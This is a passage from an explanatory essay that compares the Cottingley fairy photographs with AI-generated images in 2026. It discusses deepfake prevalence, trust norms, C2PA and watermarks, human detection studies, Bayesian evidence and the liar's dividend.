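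Someone may have arrived at the eight million figure by projecting an earlier growth rate. Sensity, a firm that tracked deepfakes, had earlier found 49,081 videos online and reported that the number was doubling nearly every six months, according to Discover Magazine's *Deepfakes*. Doubling every six months for two years would turn 500,000 into exactly eight million. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but real counts are rarely so neat. TRT World's *AI and deepfakes* (2024) gives a much lower count for 2023, at least 95,820 videos. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the count leaves out voice clips and any video that nobody found.

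Deepfakes have clearly become far more common, but the figure of eight million used in the programme about the five Cottingley photographs is a projection. Its starting figure covers only video and voice, so the projection may not include still images.

### Whether norms can restore trust

Other writers use old fakes to reassure readers. The National Science and Media Museum presents the Cottingley story as proof that image manipulation "is nothing new". Open College of the Arts' *Image-making and image-faking* makes much the same point and compares the Leeds exhibition with a tool that animates old family photographs. This long history is not reassuring on its own, because image manipulation can still get much worse.

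Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at Leeds, responds to a view he finds most clearly in the work of the philosopher Regina Rini, that recordings act as a backstop for what people say. On this view, we can check a statement against the video, and speakers are more honest because they know we might. Rini thinks we can do this because watching a video is like seeing for ourselves and doesn't require us to trust anyone. Convincing deepfakes would force us to trust whoever made the video, so we would lose the backstop.

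Habgood-Coote replies that trusting photographs has always meant relying on the practice of photography and the norms that keep it reliable, not just on our eyes. A photograph is like a thermometer reading, which is only as good as the people who design, use and maintain the instrument. If this is right, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse, and the remedy is better norms.

Habgood-Coote draws his historical evidence from the American press. Newspapers routinely altered photographs in the 1880s and 1890s, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody" faked. Following the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote describes how journalists turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. News photographers then built a professional identity around not faking, and readers came to trust them. He acknowledges that faking continued. The *New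 York Evening Graphic* printed composite pictures of scandals in the 1920s and 1930s.

Those composites are one of Habgood-Coote's main precedents, along with Mumler's spirits, Appert's Communards and the retouched press pictures. He does not include Cottingley, either in the paper or in his shorter version for Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023). The case would not have helped him much, because *The Strand* was a professional publication and still printed a reworked copy beside an assurance that the negatives were untouched. Readers who believed the pictures relied on respectable people to have checked them, which is roughly what Habgood-Coote says we all do, but those people had checked badly. Other papers ran good criticism within months, but nobody settled the matter until the cousins confessed.

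A more serious objection is that norms only restrain people who have something to lose by breaking them, such as a job or a reputation. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who says we still trust photographs because manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished". People who post anonymously have no professional reputation at stake and are hard to punish. Tech Times UK's *Fake AI Photos of Callum Turner With Dua Lipa* (2026) reports that accounts on X have been taking genuine press photographs of male celebrities, using AI to remove the men's clothes, and posting the results as real to attract attention. These images are faked after the photographer's work is done, so stricter norms for photographers would not prevent them.

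Habgood-Coote partly anticipates this. He points to a 2014 campaign in which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. Ordinary users can police each other this way, but they have to expose every new account separately, and a faker can open another with almost no effort. He also suggests cutting off the money in deepfake pornography, closing the forums where people share it, and taking down the tools. These suggestions look stronger because they don't depend on anyone's sense of shame. Governments have begun to use the law as well. In the UK, creating or requesting a deepfake intimate image of an adult without consent became an offence in February 2026.

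The norms of named news organisations still do some good, because readers can choose to believe only pictures from those organisations. This protects careful readers but does much less for the people in the pictures.

### What one famous case can show

The Cottingley case alone is enough to show that faking a photograph did not always take an expert, and that a well-read man who consults specialists can still be fooled by paper figures. But one case cannot support a sweeping claim such as the BBC's about "every era".

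The Cottingley case is an especially poor guide to how often fakes fool people, because of how it became famous. Burrow says people remember the fairies because of Doyle, and because they enjoy the thought of two girls from a backwater fooling the creator of Sherlock Holmes. If Gardner had taken the prints only to Lodge, hardly anyone would have heard of them. Fakes that fail right away mostly vanish from the record, which makes people in the past look more gullible than they were. Fakes that succeed completely are also missing, because everyone still takes them for genuine photographs. Their absence has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which group is bigger.

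Adding more famous cases doesn't solve the problem. The Conversation's list includes the fleeing cinema audience and the panic over *The War of the Worlds*, but its writer admits that press accounts of all the examples were exaggerated to some extent. Like the fairies, these cases are famous because they make a good story about foolish people.

Counts of current fakes have a similar gap. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking charity checks. This figure is better than the eight million because it is based on an actual count. But it covers only the items that fact-checkers chose to check, and it doesn't show how many people saw and believed each one.

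## How the comparison fares against AI images in 2026

The first four Cottingley photographs accurately recorded paper figures on a bank, whereas an AI-generated image has no scene to record. In *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, Crippen compares a photograph to a shadow or a fossil, since the thing it shows helped to cause it, and argues that deepfakes do harm largely because people mistake them for such traces. The two kinds of fake can look equally convincing, but they leave different evidence for an investigator.

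### What a check can show

At Cottingley, much of the useful evidence lay outside the photographs. The Wrights searched the girls' rooms for scraps of paper, and anyone who owned *Princess Mary's Gift Book* could have recognised the dancers. An AI-generated image leaves no scraps and often has no source picture that a searcher could find. Altered photographs are an exception. When accounts on X used AI to undress male celebrities, anyone could compare the results with the original press photographs.

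Checking the background doesn't help much with either the Cottingley photographs or AI images. Gardner found the real waterfall at Cottingley and counted it as evidence for the photograph. Some image models now search the web before they draw, and *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of the models available by October 2026, warns that they can put a real street sign into an incident that never happened. Several consistent pictures are weak evidence too. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent across outputs, so one person can make a set of matching fakes. Doyle made a similar mistake when he let the second set of fairy pictures settle his doubts about the girls who had taken the first.

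Investigators today have two aids that nobody had in 1920. One is C2PA, a standard for attaching to an image file a record of how it was made and edited. A cryptographic signature lets software detect later tampering with the record. The other is the watermark, a hidden pattern that an image generator writes into the pixels and a matching detector can recover. Google marks its images with a watermark called SynthID, and OpenAI uses both SynthID and C2PA records.

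A valid C2PA signature is evidence about a file's history, but it doesn't establish what was in front of the lens. If Elsie had borrowed a modern camera that signs its pictures, the record would have accurately described a single exposure with no editing, even though the fairies were made of paper. The marked plates had the same limitation. A signing camera could also photograph a print of an AI-generated image and produce a valid record. But if Snelling had retouched the first picture in software that logged his changes, C2PA might have let readers of *The Strand* see that it was a reworked copy.

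A missing C2PA record or watermark proves very little. Screenshots, file conversion and platforms' upload processing can all strip a C2PA record. A picture without a detectable watermark may be a camera photograph, a damaged copy, or the output of a model that adds no watermark. People can also run some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, on their own computers, where a hosted service's account controls don't apply. An examiner who finds no watermark is therefore in roughly Kodak's position, having found no sign of one known trick.

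Finding a watermark is much more informative. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Google's detector helped expose a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital. No test of the Cottingley plates could have given such a direct answer, because the plates had recorded what was in front of the camera. In this one respect, a watermarked AI image is easier to expose than Elsie's cut-outs were.

A picture can mislead people even when it is honestly labeled. Chinese authorities detained someone for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, although the post labeled the video as AI-generated.

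### How well people spot AI images

Doyle had the negatives, a powerful lens and the opinions of several photographic firms, whereas most people who see an AI-generated image have only the image. In studies, how well people detect these images depends heavily on which ones the researchers choose.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a web experiment that ran from August 2025 to January 2026. Each of 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 judged 20 portraits, one at a time, as real or AI. The portraits came from a pool of 70 photographs and 140 AI images that the researchers had made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. The average score was 85.2 per cent and the median was 90. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about six percentage points for each decade of age. The scores are high, but two-thirds of the pool was AI-generated, so if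 the trials had the same mix, a person who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67 per cent.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately used difficult cases, mixing real photographs with carefully selected counterparts from the image generator Midjourney in a set of 120 images. In 233 sessions, 165 people averaged 54 per cent correct, barely better than chance. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 judgements from a much larger online quiz, in which more than 12,500 people were right 62 per cent of the time.

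Pavão's test is probably the closest of the three to what a determined faker does, since a faker can generate many versions and post only the best. Image models have improved since July 2025, so Kim and Kim's figure may already be too optimistic.

Participants in all three tests were told to look for fakes, which makes fakes much easier to spot. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* describes an experiment in which seventeen radiologists examined medical images, half of them synthetic. Before learning the purpose of the study, only 41 per cent of the radiologists recognised the ChatGPT-4o images as AI-generated. Once they knew the set included fakes, they classified 75 per cent of the images correctly.

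The men who examined the Cottingley pictures already knew they might be fake. Snelling ruled out paper models because he misread the figures' movement. Experiments on spotting AI images test what people notice more than how they reason about it, so they have little bearing on mistakes like his.

They also don't test whether people believe what suits them. The better evidence on this comes from politics. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments from autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people in the United States. Respondents were more likely to doubt a scandal if it reflected badly on their own party, regardless of the evidence for it. Deepfake videos turned people against the politicians they showed about as much as other fake news and ordinary attack adverts did. These findings support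 the claim that people judge evidence by their loyalties, but not that deepfakes exploit those loyalties better than older methods, although the deepfakes of 2020 were much cruder than today's.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found something similar outside the laboratory, in comments on a tweet that shared an AI-generated recording connected with the war in Sudan. People generally distrusted the tweet, but only 10.3 per cent of the comments mentioned AI, while 37 per cent attacked the source and 15.1 per cent expressed support for the person in the recording. Many commenters were right to be suspicious, but their reasons would have led them to reject a genuine recording too.

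Belief depends on the picture as well as on loyalty. In a pre-registered experiment, *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) found that participants believed false headlines more when the accompanying images were realistic and seemed to prove the claim.

### Why a plausible fake is more dangerous

Most people in 1920 already thought that fairies were impossible, whereas many AI fakes show things that could easily have happened. Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that a picture of an event appears with probability 0.9 if the event happened, and with probability 0.01 if it did not, because somebody faked it. Let *p* be the prior, meaning the probability that a viewer gave the event before seeing the picture. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it happened, now that the picture has appeared:

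0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

A picture like this raises a prior of one in a million, which is high for fairies, to about 0.009 per cent. That is some ninety times more probable, but the fairies are still almost certainly not there. It raises a prior of 30 per cent, which might suit a rumour about an accident, to about 97 per cent.

Doyle and Gardner also look less foolish under this formula. They already believed in fairies and doubted that two village girls had the skill to fake a photograph, and on those assumptions a photograph is nearly conclusive. A sceptic who put the chance that fairies exist at one in a million would have needed the chance of a fake to be below one in a million to reach even odds, and no examination of a glass plate could have established that.

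If fakes become ten times as common, 0.01 becomes 0.1. The probability of fairies, already close to zero, falls further, but the probability of the rumoured accident falls from 97 per cent to about 79 per cent. This happens even when the picture is genuine, because the viewer can't tell that it is.

This is the core of an argument by Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) uses Brian Skyrms's account of information, on which a signal carries information by changing the probabilities of what it signals. The picture used to raise the viewer's confidence that the accident happened from 30 to 97 per cent and now raises it only to 79, so it carries less information. (On one of Skyrms's measures, the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, the information falls from 1.7 bits to 1.4.) Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes*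 (2019) explains that people trust recordings partly because faking them has been slow and expensive. When faking becomes cheap, the 0.01 probability of seeing such a picture without an accident goes up.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) replies to Fallis by comparing photographs and videos with the signals that animals send each other. It accepts that deepfakes may produce more false positives but holds that the threat could still be negligible. The disagreement is about how far the 0.01 rises, which depends on where people get their pictures. The figure may hardly change for someone who relies on a careful news agency, but could rise a great deal for someone who relies on anonymous accounts. Fallis is right that fakes push it up, but even after a tenfold increase in fakes, the picture in the example is still useful evidence.

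A recent case shows how plausible a fake can be. On 10 October 2026 a man died after entering a tiger enclosure at Yorkshire Wildlife Park. Footage of the attack spread online, and South Yorkshire Police asked people not to share it. Five days after the death, Full Fact's *Fake image of wildlife park tiger attack circulates online* (2026) reported that an AI-generated image of the attack was also circulating widely. AFP's *Trump, White House post video of UK man killed by tiger* reports that Donald Trump posted the genuine footage. He then posted an AI-generated clip of himself playing with a tiger, which LADbible's *Donald Trump slammed for sharing ‘sickening’ footage after man killed by tiger* (2026) describes as closely resembling the start of the real video.

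The tiger image also shows a limit of the formula, which gives the probability that the event happened, not that the picture is genuine. A viewer who concluded that a tiger had attacked a man was right, even though the image was fake. *Real Fakes*, a philosophical paper on online misinformation, points out that fakes can interfere with knowledge even when people's resulting beliefs are true. Someone who learned of the attack only from the AI-generated image would have held a true belief based on worthless evidence. The fairy pictures could not mislead anyone in this way because they showed no real event.

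### Scale and harm

The cousins' five pictures became famous only because a national magazine published them. Canada's privacy commissioner cited news estimates that about 1.8 million sexualised deepfakes had been made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, since 29 December 2025. The estimated hourly rate for early January works out at five pictures every three seconds. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* reports that the commissioner concluded in June 2026 that X Corp. and xAI had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for this. The companies promised quarterly reports and annual independent audits, and the commissioner reserved judgement on whether these would work.

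The fairy photographs could mislead only people who believed them, but a sexualised deepfake can humiliate the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake. Crippen expects deepfakes to become less harmful as people stop assuming that photograph-like images are true, while allowing that some will remain violations of privacy. That expectation is reasonable for faked news pictures, but it offers much less comfort to the victims of sexualised images.

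PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the damage. However, the negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.

Many AI fakes seem to do little damage. Full Fact, which reported in October 2026 that AI fakes made up nearly a quarter of its checks, has also tried to assess their effects. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, which it produced with the University of Westminster, examines 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. People in the UK saw these items tens of millions of times in total. The researchers judged that 94 of them (83.9 per cent) were substantively misleading, but that only 46 (41.1 per cent) had a substantive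 potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as violence, financial loss or damage to health. At least 48 of the misleading items therefore had little or no such potential.

These are judgements about potential harm, and the researchers say their examples are not an exhaustive sample, so the percentages may not hold for AI fakes in general. Still, they are a reason not to treat every convincing fake as an emergency. The Cottingley pictures would probably have been classed as misleading but mostly harmless, although Elsie lost her job over the publicity.

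A fake can also cause harm before anyone has checked it. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon coincided with a brief dip in share prices before officials denied the story. Critics of the fairy photographs had months to write to the newspapers, and nothing urgent depended on whether the photographs were real.

### Doubt about genuine pictures

Widespread fakery also gives people a reason to doubt real pictures. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for Full Fact in which just 3 per cent of people found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated. Someone who wants to explain away a real recording can exploit this uncertainty by calling the recording fake, and the advantage they gain is called the liar's dividend.

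*The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, provides the main experimental evidence. They ran five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read or watched news reports about real political scandals. Some respondents then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The researchers thought such a claim might work by making people unsure what was true or by rallying the politician's supporters against opponents.

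The claim worked for written reports. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that in one of the studies, 44 per cent of those who had only read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also saw the denial. The researchers found no significant effect for video reports, which is surprising because worries about deepfakes gave rise to the idea of the liar's dividend. They suggested that false claims about video might become more effective as people grew more aware of deepfakes.

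Later work somewhat supports this prediction. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants video evidence of one of two potential scandals, followed by either an apology from the politician or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Participants rated the politician's leadership ability higher after the false claim. However, apologising means admitting the offence, which may itself lower a politician's standing. The result therefore shows that lying can leave a politician better off than apologising, but not that it leaves them better off than staying silent.

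People can doubt genuine photographs even when no one has falsely called them fake. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,870 UK adults saw the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many of those who saw the real photograph thought it was synthetic. Among participants who believed their image was AI-generated, demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality were both about ten percentage points lower, even when the photograph was authentic. The researchers treat the belief as the cause, but some people may have suspected the photograph because they already distrusted the outlet.

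Training may reduce this kind of error. *Generative AI literacy training improves intelligence analysts' discrimination* (2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts, who judged 72 per cent of images correctly before training and improved by nine points afterwards. Most of the gain came from real images, on which their accuracy rose by 14.2 points. Because the sample was so small, the true gain on real images could be anywhere from about one point to 28.

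Cottingley offers no clear parallel to the liar's dividend, in which someone benefits from calling a genuine photograph fake. The people who called the fairies fake were right. The closest case is that of the company that mistook the real background for theatrical scenery, but its mistake helped Gardner defend a fake.
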